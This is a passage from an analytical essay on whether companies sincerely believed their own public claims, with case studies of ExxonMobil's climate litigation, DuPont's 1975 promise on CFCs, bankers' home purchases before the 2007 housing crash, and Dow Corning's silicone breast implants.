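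ExxonMobil answered that these were two different tools. It said it used a "proxy cost" to represent the overall effect of future climate policies when forecasting world energy demand. It separately estimated the emissions charges that a particular project would face, which might be much lower in a country with weak climate laws. In December 2019 Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for the company, finding that the state had not proved that ExxonMobil made any material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. In his view, such investors would not have based their decisions on speculative costs two or three decades away.

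The state lost even though the Martin Act, unlike ordinary fraud law, does not require proof of an intent to deceive. The state had dropped its ordinary fraud claims at the end of the trial. The ruling is a defeat for the theory that ExxonMobil cheated shareholders over carbon costs, but it doesn't show that the company's public statements about climate science were sincere or accurate. Ostrager wrote that this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and that he was not absolving ExxonMobil of responsibility for its emissions. He did not have to decide whether Raymond believed his 1996 speech or whether Mobil's advertisements had misled newspaper readers.

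### Boulder's case in the Supreme Court

In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and two Suncor companies for the local costs of climate effects such as wildfire and drought. They allege that the companies sold fossil fuels while knowing the danger and misled the public to keep demand high. The trial court dismissed a claim under Colorado's consumer-protection law but let others proceed, including public nuisance and trespass. In May 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court agreed that federal law did not block the remaining claims.

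Boulder's supporters treat the documents as central evidence. Brulle and colleagues argue that the companies' public doubts cannot have reflected uncertainty in their own research, which had repeatedly confirmed the conclusions of independent scientists. That argument is reasonable for the late 1990s but too strong for the early 1980s, when Exxon's scientists were still waiting for a detectable trend. Brulle and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on ExxonMobil because more of its papers have come to light. Their evidence about Suncor is much thinner. They note, for example, that its predecessor, Sun Oil, belonged to the trade association whose president warned members about carbon dioxide in 1965.

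The companies rely mainly on legal arguments. In their *Brief for the Petitioners* (2026), Suncor Energy and Exxon Mobil accept that greenhouse gases contribute to climate change and refer to their marketing as "allegedly deceptive". They argue that one state's courts cannot award damages for emissions from every state and country, and that the Clean Air Act bars the claims in any case. The best source for ExxonMobil's account of the documents is still its response to the 2015 reporting, in which it said that it had researched and discussed climate risks openly for nearly 40 years.

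The US Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to hear *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* (2025) and told the parties to address whether it has jurisdiction. The docket shows that the justices heard argument on 5 October 2026, without Justice Samuel Alito, and had issued no decision as of 26 November. According to Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter*, they seemed reluctant to hold that the Constitution forbids climate suits like this one, but they also questioned whether the suits could succeed. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, considered the outcome open. The Court normally decides its cases by early summer, so a ruling is likely by about early July 2027. If the eight justices split evenly, the Colorado ruling will stand.

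The justices don't have to decide whether the companies believed their own advertisements. If the companies win on federal law, a Boulder jury may never see the documents, and the nearly 60 similar suits counted in Suncor Energy's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (2026) would be much less likely to succeed. If Boulder wins, the case goes back to Colorado, where the city and county would have to prove, for their deception claims, that the companies misled the public and that this contributed to the damage in Boulder.

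## DuPont and the ozone layer: a promise to stop if proved wrong

DuPont, an American chemical company and the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), argued for more than a decade that nobody had shown these gases to be dangerous enough to restrict. It also publicly promised to stop making them if good evidence of harm appeared. George Weissman had made a similar promise for Philip Morris in 1954, which the company never acted on. DuPont acted on its promise in March 1988, less than three weeks after its chairman had refused to do so.

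Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans because the gases barely react with anything and so neither burn nor poison people. For the same reason, almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs released up to then were still in the air, as Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, recount. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gases would go. They would drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would break them apart and free chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and then loses it to a stray oxygen atom (O):

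Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 all this was a prediction. Even Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*, a policy article from outside the industry, acknowledged that no measurements had yet confirmed a fall in global ozone.

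### A promise in The New York Times

On 30 June 1975 DuPont said in an advertisement in The New York Times that if "reputable evidence" showed that some fluorocarbons "cause a health hazard through depletion of the ozone layer", it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". The fullest quotation of the advertisement comes from *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, but the company never disowned the pledge, and its chairman reaffirmed it in 1988.

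DuPont's condition for stopping changed with the speaker. Two months before the advertisement, Clark Coffman of DuPont's Freon division (Freon was its brand name for CFCs) had testified against a bill to ban aerosol cans in Nevada. According to the Nevada Assembly's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975), he said DuPont would withdraw the products voluntarily if studies found them "deleterious to the ozone". Damage to the ozone layer would have been enough, without proof of a health hazard. A year later another DuPont scientist, Ward (1976), in *The Future of Fluorocarbons*, spoke of "creditable scientific evidence that existing products must be restricted". That condition is much harder to meet, because atmospheric chemistry alone can't establish that a product must be restricted.

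None of these versions specified an amount of ozone loss, who would judge the evidence, or a date for ending production. Coffman did tell the legislators to expect answers from the research by the end of 1977.

### Research, lobbying and substitutes

DuPont helped pay for that research. Ward put the industry's spending at more than $1.5 million in 1975 and expected the three-year total to pass $5 million, most of it for work that companies commissioned from outside scientists. Meanwhile, DuPont opposed state bans and supported a federal bill that would require regulators to find probable harm before restricting anything.

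Ward had a serious case for waiting. Even if Molina and Rowland were right, he said, delaying action until 1978 would destroy at most an extra 0.5% of the world's ozone, and American aerosols would account for only about 0.1%. Ozone thins towards the equator, so a loss of 0.1% was like moving eight miles south. But the calculation assumed that the wait would end in 1978. Americans did stop using CFCs in most spray cans around then, because consumer companies abandoned them and the government banned them. Other uses continued, and *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* (Linden, 1993) reports that manufacturers worldwide made nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978 and 1988.

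In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted a 16% loss of ozone, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending its rules beyond aerosols. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which lobbied against the extension. The Alliance included companies that used CFCs as well as those that made them, so it could send a worried refrigeration company to meet almost any member of Congress.

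DuPont also cut back its work on substitutes, on which it had spent $15 million in the late 1970s. Linden writes that the company almost stopped the research shortly after Ronald Reagan's election in November 1980, because no further regulation was in prospect. Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to the science. In reports in 1982 and 1983, the Academy lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to 2–4%. If Linden has the date right, though, the cut came before these reports. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, explained that the substitutes cost more and could never compete while customers were free to buy CFCs. That is a sound commercial reason, but it means DuPont's spending depended more on the prospect of regulation than on the evidence. The cut also made the 1975 promise harder to keep, since in 1986 DuPont still needed about five years to bring substitutes to market.

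The Academy's estimates were falling, so someone could sincerely have doubted in 1983 that CFCs were an urgent danger. DuPont's statements about its own sales are harder to excuse. Its representatives told scientists that the CFC market was "mature", which made the hazard look small because the forecasts depended heavily on future production. When Ralph Cicerone, an atmospheric chemist, said in 1984 that the market was growing, a DuPont manager attacked him as irresponsible. Cicerone was right, and Linden puts the growth at roughly 7% a year. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who had believed the industry, later accused it of "stating lies". DuPont officials replied that they had not known until 1986 that the market would grow, and that sales had looked flat between 1980 and 1983. The recession of 1982 makes this partly believable, but DuPont should have known more about its own business than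 anyone else did.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following summer, two DuPont scientists, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, concluded in an internal review that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. Senior managers accepted their advice to hold production at its existing level. By September, DuPont had issued a public position statement, which maintained that current emissions posed "no immediate hazard" but acknowledged that high growth would deplete the ozone layer and called for worldwide limits. DuPont had brought its public position into line with the internal review in about three months, whereas ExxonMobil ran newspaper advertisements for years that were at odds with its scientists' conclusions.

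### Three weeks in March 1988

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont supported it but thought the science justified only a limit on production, without immediate cuts. That month a research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole. C&EN (1988), a chemists' magazine, reports that chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, rose to about 500 times its normal level as ozone fell sharply.

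Three US senators then wrote to remind DuPont of its promise. In his reply of 4 March 1988, Heckert stood by the 1975 commitment but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", and that there was "no available measure" of how much CFCs had contributed to any ozone change. This was already a strained reading of the evidence from Antarctica. McFarland was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists who were about to report on this subject, so at least one person at DuPont presumably had some idea of what the panel would say, though it is unclear whether Heckert did.

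The panel, chaired by Watson, published a summary of its findings on 15 March (Watson 1988). After allowing for natural cycles, it found that ozone over a broad band of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986, and by up to 6.2% in winter. The winter losses were larger than the models had predicted. The panel held man-made chlorine primarily responsible for the Antarctic hole, but was more cautious about the northern losses, writing that these "may be due wholly, or in part" to the build-up of trace gases, mainly CFCs.

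McFarland and Steed immediately recommended that DuPont curtail production, and senior managers agreed within a week. On 24 March the company announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988). CFCs were then bringing in $600 million a year. DuPont officials said that the senators' letter had not influenced them. When they called on several senators that day to explain the new policy, they left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

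### Why DuPont reversed

According to DuPont, the evidence had met its condition. Dwight Bedsole, a company official, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects of the decision "one time that week". The timing supports him, since Heckert had refused on 4 March and the main thing to change before 24 March was the panel's report. The panel had measured a loss of ozone, but nobody had measured any resulting increase in skin cancer, so a company looking for an excuse could have insisted that the "health hazard" in its advertisement remained unproved. DuPont didn't, which counts in its favour.

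Maxwell and Briscoe think money mattered more. The aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for over a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the expertise to make them. Customers would pay such prices only if governments took CFCs off the market, so regulation could make a poor business more profitable. Mostafa Tolba, the former head of the UN Environment Programme, made a similar argument and added that the patents on CFCs had expired. DuPont officials denied that patents had influenced them.

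The prospect of profit explains DuPont's change of policy in 1986 better than it explains the timing of its 1988 decision, because the substitutes were no more profitable on 24 March than on 4 March. DuPont's bet also failed to some extent. Electronics firms, which bought the most profitable of its remaining CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards altogether. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the replacements.

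It is also possible that DuPont was simply getting ahead of regulators. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reports that after the Montreal signing the EPA proposed cutting production to half its 1986 level by 1998, and some members of Congress wanted to go further. DuPont officials recognised that the panel's findings would speed up the timetable. Its head of external affairs urged colleagues to act before other producers did and get the credit. But in March 1988 no rule required a complete phase-out. The EPA's administrator first called for one that September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

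These explanations are hard to separate because the panel's report strengthened both the evidence and the case for regulation on the same day. The most useful comparison is with 1980, when DuPont faced a forecast of 16% ozone loss, had no profitable substitute, and organised a lobby. That comparison is imperfect because a forecast is weaker evidence than a measured loss. The report probably determined when DuPont acted, while the prospect of selling substitutes made it much easier to act. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of good faith than if the company had expected to lose the business altogether.

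### Judging a conditional promise

A vague promise to stop is weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company can make one as easily as a sincere one. Anyone weighing such a promise, whether from a chemical firm or an AI company, can ask whether the condition was specific, who would judge whether it had been met, and whether the company kept the promise when doing so was expensive.

DuPont's condition was vague. A more specific version might have committed the company to stop selling CFCs within five years if the National Academy of Sciences found a measured ozone loss of 1% and attributed most of it to chlorine. Signing that in 1975 would have been evidence that DuPont sincerely thought Molina and Rowland were wrong, because a company that believed them would have had much more to fear from signing.

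DuPont also decided for itself whether the evidence met the terms of its promise. Linden reports that one of its scientists was still arguing in print in 1982 that CFCs were short-lived, though DuPont scientists later agreed that this question had largely been settled in the 1970s. The Ozone Trends Panel was more independent, with Rowland and Cicerone among its members as well as McFarland, but it had no say in whether its findings triggered the promise. Because the promise was public, outsiders could at least try to hold DuPont to it. The senators could quote it back to the company, and people generally regarded their letter as an embarrassment for DuPont.

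DuPont kept its promise late and in stages. The March announcement had no end date. The company later aimed for 2000. According to the Cry Wolf Project, a collection of failed industry warnings, DuPont testified in January 1990 that bringing the deadline forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". In October 1991, after scientists reported that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, DuPont itself chose 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). In an advertisement the following April, it promised to stop selling CFCs, but only in the United States and other developed countries.

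## Mortgage securities: bankers who bet their own homes

Economists have studied the homes that managers in the mortgage-securities business bought and sold, to find out whether they expected the housing crash that began in 2007. These purchases and sales are useful evidence because a house is a large part of most families' wealth, and because addiction can't explain why a banker buys a second home, as it can why a tobacco executive smokes. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on the makers of cigarettes, oil or CFCs.

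Securitisation turns home loans into bonds. A bank pools thousands of mortgages and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments in slices called tranches. The junior tranches take the first losses, which protects the senior ones. Before the crash, banks also pooled the riskier tranches into new securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which they also divided into tranches.

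### Cassano's one dollar

The insurer American International Group (AIG) sold protection on the most senior slices of CDOs through contracts called credit default swaps. In August 2007, Joseph Cassano, who ran the division that sold them, said it was hard to see a scenario "within any kind of realm of reason" in which AIG lost one dollar on the swaps. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats this remark as the embodiment of pre-crisis hubris. In September 2008, the US government had to rescue the company. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) puts AIG's losses on the swaps at more than $30 billion.

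Cassano did not retract the remark, but said in *Testimony of Joseph J. Cassano Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010) that he had meant he expected no real losses, as opposed to accounting losses from a temporary fall in market prices. He still thought there would have been few real losses if AIG had kept the contracts. McDonald and Paulson checked this by following the securities until October 2014, and found that a number of them had permanently lost part of their principal. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York later reported a $6.6 billion profit on the securities it took over, but this is weak support for Cassano's view. The Mercatus Center points out that the Fed's rescue vehicle had paid only half the purchase price, because collateral that AIG had already handed over covered the rest.

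Cassano was wrong, but he may well have been sincere. His division stopped insuring new deals that contained subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) at the end of 2005, after its head trader grew worried about them. It then considered hedging the older contracts but decided not to, which suggests it thought they were safe. Cassano also testified that he had offered to take no bonus for 2007 unless the accounting losses reversed, and that AIG turned the offer down. If he had expected the losses to be permanent, he would have been offering to give up a lot of money. However, we have only his word for this, and he might have found a large bonus hard to justify by then anyway.

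### What the managers did with their own money

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied people one or two levels below Cassano. They drew names from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, and checked 613 names to find 400 mid-level managers whose property dealings they could trace in public records. Most were vice-presidents or managing directors who issued, traded or invested in mortgage securities. The researchers deliberately took more people from the firms most associated with the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers, Citigroup and AIG.

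They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The analysts are the more useful comparison, because they worked for similar firms and their incomes also rose during the boom. If the managers had bought more houses simply because they had large bonuses to spend, the analysts should have bought more too.

Managers who foresaw the crash could have sold homes before it came. But in 2005, the managers overall sold 2.4 homes per 100 homeowners without replacing them, fewer than either of the other groups. They sold somewhat more than the others in 2007 and 2008, apparently because many of them had lost their jobs.

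Moving house is expensive and a crash is hard to time, so a manager who expected one might have kept their home but avoided buying more housing. To test for this caution, Cheng and colleagues counted purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive ones. They left out first homes, which people often buy because they are starting a family. In 2005, the managers made 12.1 such purchases per 100 homeowners and the analysts made 7.0. That gap is statistically significant, but the gap between managers and lawyers is not. The gap between managers and analysts was much larger in southern California, where the bubble was more extreme, than in New York, but the Californian comparison included only 52 people.

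A clever manager might also have bought during the boom and sold at the peak. The researchers therefore compared each person's returns with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in early 2000 and never trading again. Trading after that date lowered the managers' returns by 3.8 percentage points and the returns of each of the other groups by 2.0. Managers who issued mortgage securities, who presumably knew the most about what was in them, lost 7.2 points by trading, compared with 1.6 for those who invested in them.

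The last possibility is that the managers expected a crash but wanted a nice house anyway. If so, they should have spent cautiously, since a crash would also end their bonuses. But the average price they paid rose from 3.2 times their income before the boom to 3.4 times during it, and the other groups' ratios rose too. During the crisis the managers were also quicker than the other groups to sell the homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

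| | Managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 homeowners, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Second homes and moves to dearer homes, per 100 homeowners, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Effect of trading on returns, 2000–2010 (percentage points) | −3.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Average home price as a multiple of income, 2004–2006 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

These figures make it very hard to believe that the typical manager knew a crash was coming. They are less informative about any one person. If managers who foresaw the crash would have made 6 such purchases per 100 in 2005 instead of 12 (the 6 is an invented figure), a purchase that year would have a likelihood ratio of only 2 in favour of sincerity. The averages could also hide a minority who knew. If one manager in ten had foreseen the crash and bought nothing, the other nine would have had to make 13.4 purchases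 per 100 to produce the same average of 12.1, and the study is too small to distinguish those two rates.

Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so they could not rule out that some had protected themselves by betting against housebuilders' shares. They think this probably mattered little, because such bets are costly and the shares don't closely follow the price of a particular house. They also found no sign that the managers had shifted the risk to their lenders by making smaller down payments.

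An outsider who copied the managers' housing decisions would have lost money. In an earlier draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers, who knew the market but did not package mortgages, did better with their own homes than the managers did.

### The emails about garbage

Lawsuits against Morgan Stanley, Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan Chase revealed emails in which insiders derided mortgage securities as garbage. According to Cheng and colleagues, the writers tended to be people who helped issue CDOs and were rarely top executives. They therefore did much the same work as some of the managers in the study.

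The emails don't necessarily contradict the house purchases. The managers were not subprime borrowers, and Cheng and colleagues warn that we can't infer from the managers' homes what they thought of subprime loans. A trader could think that a bundle of loans was garbage and still expect house prices to rise. Rising prices made bad loans look less dangerous, because a borrower who fell behind could sell the house or refinance. The lawyers who sued the banks also had good reason to pick out the most damaging messages, which may have come from an unusually cynical minority.

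Whether a banker was sincere depends on the claim. Bankers who told the public that house prices would not collapse nationwide probably believed it. But a banker who called a bond garbage in an email and then told a customer it was sound was not sincere, even if that banker had also bought a beach house.

### Bank chiefs who kept their shares

The people who ran the banks also lost a great deal. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined 95 American financial firms. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times that year's pay. The researchers found no evidence that chief executives sold off these holdings in 2007 or 2008, and many lost enormous sums on them. If anything, banks whose chief executives had more money at stake did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the crisis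 took these executives by surprise.

Other scholars think executives' pay may have encouraged them to take risks. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann studied Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers and concluded that the possibility that pay had influenced executives' risk-taking "should not be dismissed but rather taken seriously" (quoted in Bhagat and Bolton, 2011). The economist Alan Blinder has compared the incentive to a coin toss in which heads makes an executive fabulously rich and tails still leaves the executive very rich. An executive who has already collected years of bonuses can lose a fortune in shares and remain wealthy.

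The dispute is mainly about why the banks took such large risks, and both sides could be right without any executive having lied. Generous pay can tempt people to gamble even when they expect to win. But an executive who knew that the shares were about to collapse would have gained by selling them, however large the earlier bonuses. Keeping them is therefore evidence of sincerity. Buying a second home is stronger evidence, because bank chiefs may keep shares out of loyalty, or because they have to disclose sales and this might alarm investors, and neither reason explains buying a house.

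### How denial spreads through a group

Many insiders evidently failed to see the crash coming despite having access to the data. In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) proposes that people throughout a firm can come to deny bad news without being ordered to, because their colleagues' behavior makes self-deception worthwhile for each of them.

His model starts with a group of people working on a joint project, such as a bank's mortgage business. They all receive the same news about its prospects, so nobody is copying a colleague who might know more. If the news is bad, each person either faces it or denies it, perhaps by explaining it away or not thinking about it. Each then decides whether to keep investing effort in the project, and spends some time looking forward to the result or dreading it. Finally the result arrives, and each person receives

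θ × [α × own investment + (1 − α) × colleagues' average investment].

Here θ is the value of the project, α is how much a person's own choice affects their outcome, and investment is 1 if they invest and 0 if they don't. Denial makes the wait more pleasant, but it leads people to invest when they shouldn't.

Whether denial is contagious depends on whether θ is still positive after bad news. If it is, as it might be for a bank making ordinary mortgages in a mild recession, colleagues who ignore the news keep working and everyone benefits. That makes the news easier to face, so denial limits itself. If θ is negative, colleagues who ignore the news make the coming loss bigger, which makes the truth more painful to accept and denial more attractive. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

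An example with invented numbers shows how the switch happens. Suppose θ is 10 if the project is sound and −10 if it is not, and α is one half. Investing costs 2, hope or dread is worth 60% of the payoff a person expects, and people who deny the news forget it completely. The news is bad, so θ is −10.

If everyone else accepts the bad news, nobody else invests, and a person who also accepts it ends up with 0. A person who alone denies it pays 2 to invest, gains 6 from false hope and then loses 5, for a total of −1, so accepting the news is better.

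If everyone else denies the news, a realist loses 5 because of their investments and suffers 3 of dread beforehand, for a total of −8. Someone who joins in the denial pays 2, enjoys 6 of hope and then loses 10, for a total of −6. Each person is now better off denying the news, even though they would all do better, at 0, if they faced it together.

Denial spreads more easily when people's fates are closely tied and leaving is hard, for instance because their savings are in the company's shares. Bénabou notes that employees held 30% of Bear Stearns's stock until its last day. Denial also tends to spread from the top down, because staff can lose their jobs as a result of a manager's delusions, while their own delusions do the manager much less harm. In asset markets, investors who ignore a warning keep building or buying, which makes the eventual fall in prices worse. The prospect of a deeper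 fall gives others a reason to stop investing, but it also increases the loss they would have to admit on what they already own, and if the second effect is stronger, they keep investing too.

In a bank like this, a memo about rising defaults would not prove that the managers who read it were lying when they called the business safe. They might have explained it away and bought a second home. A firm could try to avoid this by protecting dissenters before there is any bad news to suppress, because once it comes, the staff might all prefer not to hear it.

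The evidence for the model is suggestive at best. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. He cited research by Christopher Foote and colleagues, who found that bank analysts understood fairly well what a fall in house prices would do to their securities but thought one very unlikely, even after prices had begun to drop nationwide. That looks like denial. The home purchases also fit the model, but an ordinary mistake would explain them equally well. The managers' buying exceeded the analysts' by the most in 2005, when prices were still rising and there was less bad news to deny. Cheng and colleagues also accept that even someone who weighed all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble.

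## Silicone breast implants: damaging documents and a charge that failed

Dow Corning, the leading maker of silicone breast implants, sold a product that leaked and sometimes broke, and tested it poorly. It lost a fraud case after a jury concluded from its internal papers that it had been careless and deceitful. Many people also took those papers as proof that silicone had made women ill. The company denied that its implants caused autoimmune disease, and the best later studies support that denial.

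Silicone gel implants are silicone envelopes filled with soft gel. Surgeons have used them since the early 1960s to enlarge breasts or rebuild them after a mastectomy. Some local harms are well established. The envelope can rupture, small amounts of gel can seep through it even when it is intact (gel bleed), and scar tissue can tighten around the implant and harden the breast. In most of the big lawsuits, plaintiffs made the more serious claim that escaped silicone provoked the immune system to attack the patient's own tissues, causing diseases throughout the body such as lupus, scleroderma and rheumatoid arthritis. Regulators linked implants to a separate disease, a rare lymphoma (a cancer of immune cells), only in 2011, long after the main trials.

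### What the juries saw

Maria Stern won the first major case in 1984. *Silicone Breast Implant Litigation* (Schleiter, 2010) reports that her lawyers produced internal documents suggesting that Dow Corning knew about high rupture rates and gel bleed. The jury awarded her $211,000 in compensation and $1.5 million in punitive damages for an autoimmune disease.

Mariann Hopkins, who had received Dow Corning implants after a double mastectomy, sued the company in 1988. In 1979 a doctor had diagnosed her with mixed connective tissue disease, which causes fatigue, weakness and joint pain, and in 1986 her surgeon found that the implants had ruptured. The Ninth Circuit summarised her evidence in *Hopkins v. Dow Corning Corp* (1994). Dow Corning had given a "Mammary Task Force" less than five months to get a softer gel implant to market. When one member warned of possible gel bleed, the company ignored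 design changes that would have reduced it. It told salesmen to wash their samples in the nearest restroom, because the implants became oily with handling. It also dipped the envelopes only once because this was easier and cheaper, although a task force member had proposed several dips to make them more even and less likely to rupture.

The company had done no research on long-term health effects, and its longest safety study had lasted 80 days. *Another Blow to Implants*, a news report on the trial, quotes a memo in which a company scientist wrote that "we have no valid long-term implant data." It also reports that some employees had voiced concern about medical risks since 1970.

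The most damaging evidence concerned four dogs given implants. All seemed well after six months, but after two years inflammation around the implants suggested an immune reaction. Dow Corning kept the results to itself for several years, then published them without the bad findings and implied that the implants were safe.

A company's own animal tests can be strong evidence of harm, but only of the kinds of harm they can detect. Bodies react to most foreign objects, so some inflammation around an implant is likely whether or not the implant causes lupus. Suppose, with invented figures, that the dogs had a 95% chance of developing inflammation if implants cause disease throughout the body and an 80% chance if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so a listener who started at even odds should end up only 54% sure that implants cause such disease, though hiding the result was still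 dishonest.

*The Dow Corning Corporation*, a University of Virginia teaching case whose writers agreed with the company to change people's names, gives an account of the 80-day study that is more favorable to the company. In this account, Dow Corning's chemists thought the new gel needed no more testing because its ingredients were familiar. The company's biologists disagreed, and management sided with them and paid an outside laboratory to test the gel in rabbits for 90 days. The company was eager to start selling, so it got the laboratory's consent to stop ten days early. The laboratory reported that the inflammation had faded and blamed it on the surgery, but the Ninth Circuit, apparently referring to the same study, described an immune response caused by the gel.

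The physician Marcia Angell (1996), in *Science on Trial*, judged that the papers contained no evidence of danger but showed that in the 1970s the company cared more about selling a softer implant than about making sure it was safe. She is a little too generous, since the complaints about ruptures were evidence of a local danger, but she seems to be right about autoimmune disease.

### What the company told patients

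In its defence, Dow Corning (1995) published extracts from its leaflets. In 1965 it told surgeons that all synthetic materials raised "presently unanswerable questions" about long-term safety in the body. By the early 1970s, its booklet for patients said that an implant should last "for a natural lifetime", though it added that nobody had yet had one that long. The extract from the 1977–1979 editions repeats the claim without the caveat.

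In December 1977 a company official, Frank Lewis, wrote that ruptures were "still recurring at an inordinate rate" and that surgeons' mistakes could not explain them all. The memo was among hundreds of pages the company released in February 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Data Raises New Concerns on Breast Implant Safety*. Robert Rylee, who ran the company's health care businesses, replied that most complaints concerned implants that broke while surgeons were inserting them, and that reported ruptures had never exceeded 0.5%. That figure must understate the total rupture rate, because ruptures that women don't know about go unreported.

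Dow Corning's warnings became much franker in 1985. It told surgeons that an implant's life expectancy was unpredictable, that some patients had reported symptoms suggesting an immune reaction, and that the long-term effects of loose gel were "currently unknown". Critics said the Stern verdict had forced these disclosures, while the company said it had simply kept up with the medical literature. Either way, Dow Corning, unlike the tobacco companies, became less reassuring as complaints accumulated.

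In 1992 Dow Corning said it had known for 20 years that gel seeped out of its implants but had not believed this caused health problems. Some of this reassurance was probably reputation-driven. According to SourceWatch's *Science Under Pressure*, a campaigners' account, the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller advised the company to rebuild its reputation with data from seemingly independent researchers. But the company may also have believed what it said. Nobody seems to have found a Dow Corning memo in which a scientist privately accepted that implants caused autoimmune disease, comparable to Alan Rodgman's memo on cigarettes.

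### Verdicts, a ban and a bankruptcy

In December 1991 the jury found that Dow Corning had committed fraud and awarded Hopkins $840,000 in compensation and $6.5 million in punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in 1994, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the company's appeal, as The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reports. The jurors also accepted that the implants had caused her disease, but no one had yet done a good study comparing women with and without implants.

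In April 1992 the FDA banned silicone gel implants except in clinical trials of reconstruction after cancer surgery. Its commissioner explained that the manufacturers had not proved the implants safe, and that nobody had found them dangerous. Angell writes that many women were not reassured, because they could not see why the agency would take such a drastic step unless it knew of a serious risk. Dow Corning faced about 20,000 lawsuits within two years.

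In 1994 the manufacturers agreed to a class settlement of $4.25 billion. Nearly half of all women with implants registered for it, and half of those said they were already ill. The money could not cover so many claims, so Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy protection and the settlement collapsed. A $3.2 billion agreement in 1998 let the company emerge from bankruptcy, according to EBSCO's *Silicone breast implant cases*. The number of claims was poor evidence that implants caused disease, because the terms were generous and nobody had counted how many similar women without implants were ill.

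### Counting sick women

Some women with implants would have become ill anyway. Angell estimated that about 1% of American women had implants and about 1% had connective tissue disease. Among 100 million women, about 10,000 would therefore have both by chance. Each of them could sincerely blame her implants, and lawyers could find many such plaintiffs. To find out whether implants raise the risk, researchers have to compare rates of disease in women with and without them.

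In June 1994, researchers at the Mayo Clinic published the first such study. They compared women with implants to women of the same age without them, looking for twelve connective tissue diseases and related symptoms. The relative risk, which is the rate in women with implants divided by the rate in women without them, was 1, meaning no difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 3, so the study could not rule out a tripling of the risk. In 1995 the larger Nurses' Health Study, run from Harvard, found a relative risk of 0.6.

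A third study, the Women's Health Cohort Study, did find a higher risk. Among 395,543 female health professionals, 10,830 of whom reported implants, the relative risk was about 1.25, with an interval of 1.08 to 1.41, according to the case report *Polyarteritis Nodosa Presenting as Digital Gangrene and Breast Lesion*. But the women reported their own diagnoses, and Angell notes that they filled in their questionnaires after the ban and the publicity. Women with implants may have been more likely to report a disease they had just read about.

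Courts were slower to accept the research. In late 1995 a Nevada jury awarded $14.1 million against Dow Chemical, a parent company of Dow Corning, even though Dow Chemical's lawyers had cited both the Mayo and Harvard studies. In *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1996), Judge Robert Jones of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon appointed four independent scientific advisers and then excluded expert testimony that implants caused disease throughout the body. A separate panel advising the judge in charge of all the federal cases studied the question for two years and also found that the evidence did not show that implants caused disease.

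Congress had meanwhile asked for a full review. A 13-member committee that took only government money wrote the Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999). The committee heard from women who had become ill, but gave most weight to published studies with comparison groups. According to Schleiter's summary, it concluded that implants did not cause autoimmune disease. It also found that implants could cause local problems such as hardening and scarring, and would eventually rupture and need removal or replacement.

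### Were the studies too small and too short?

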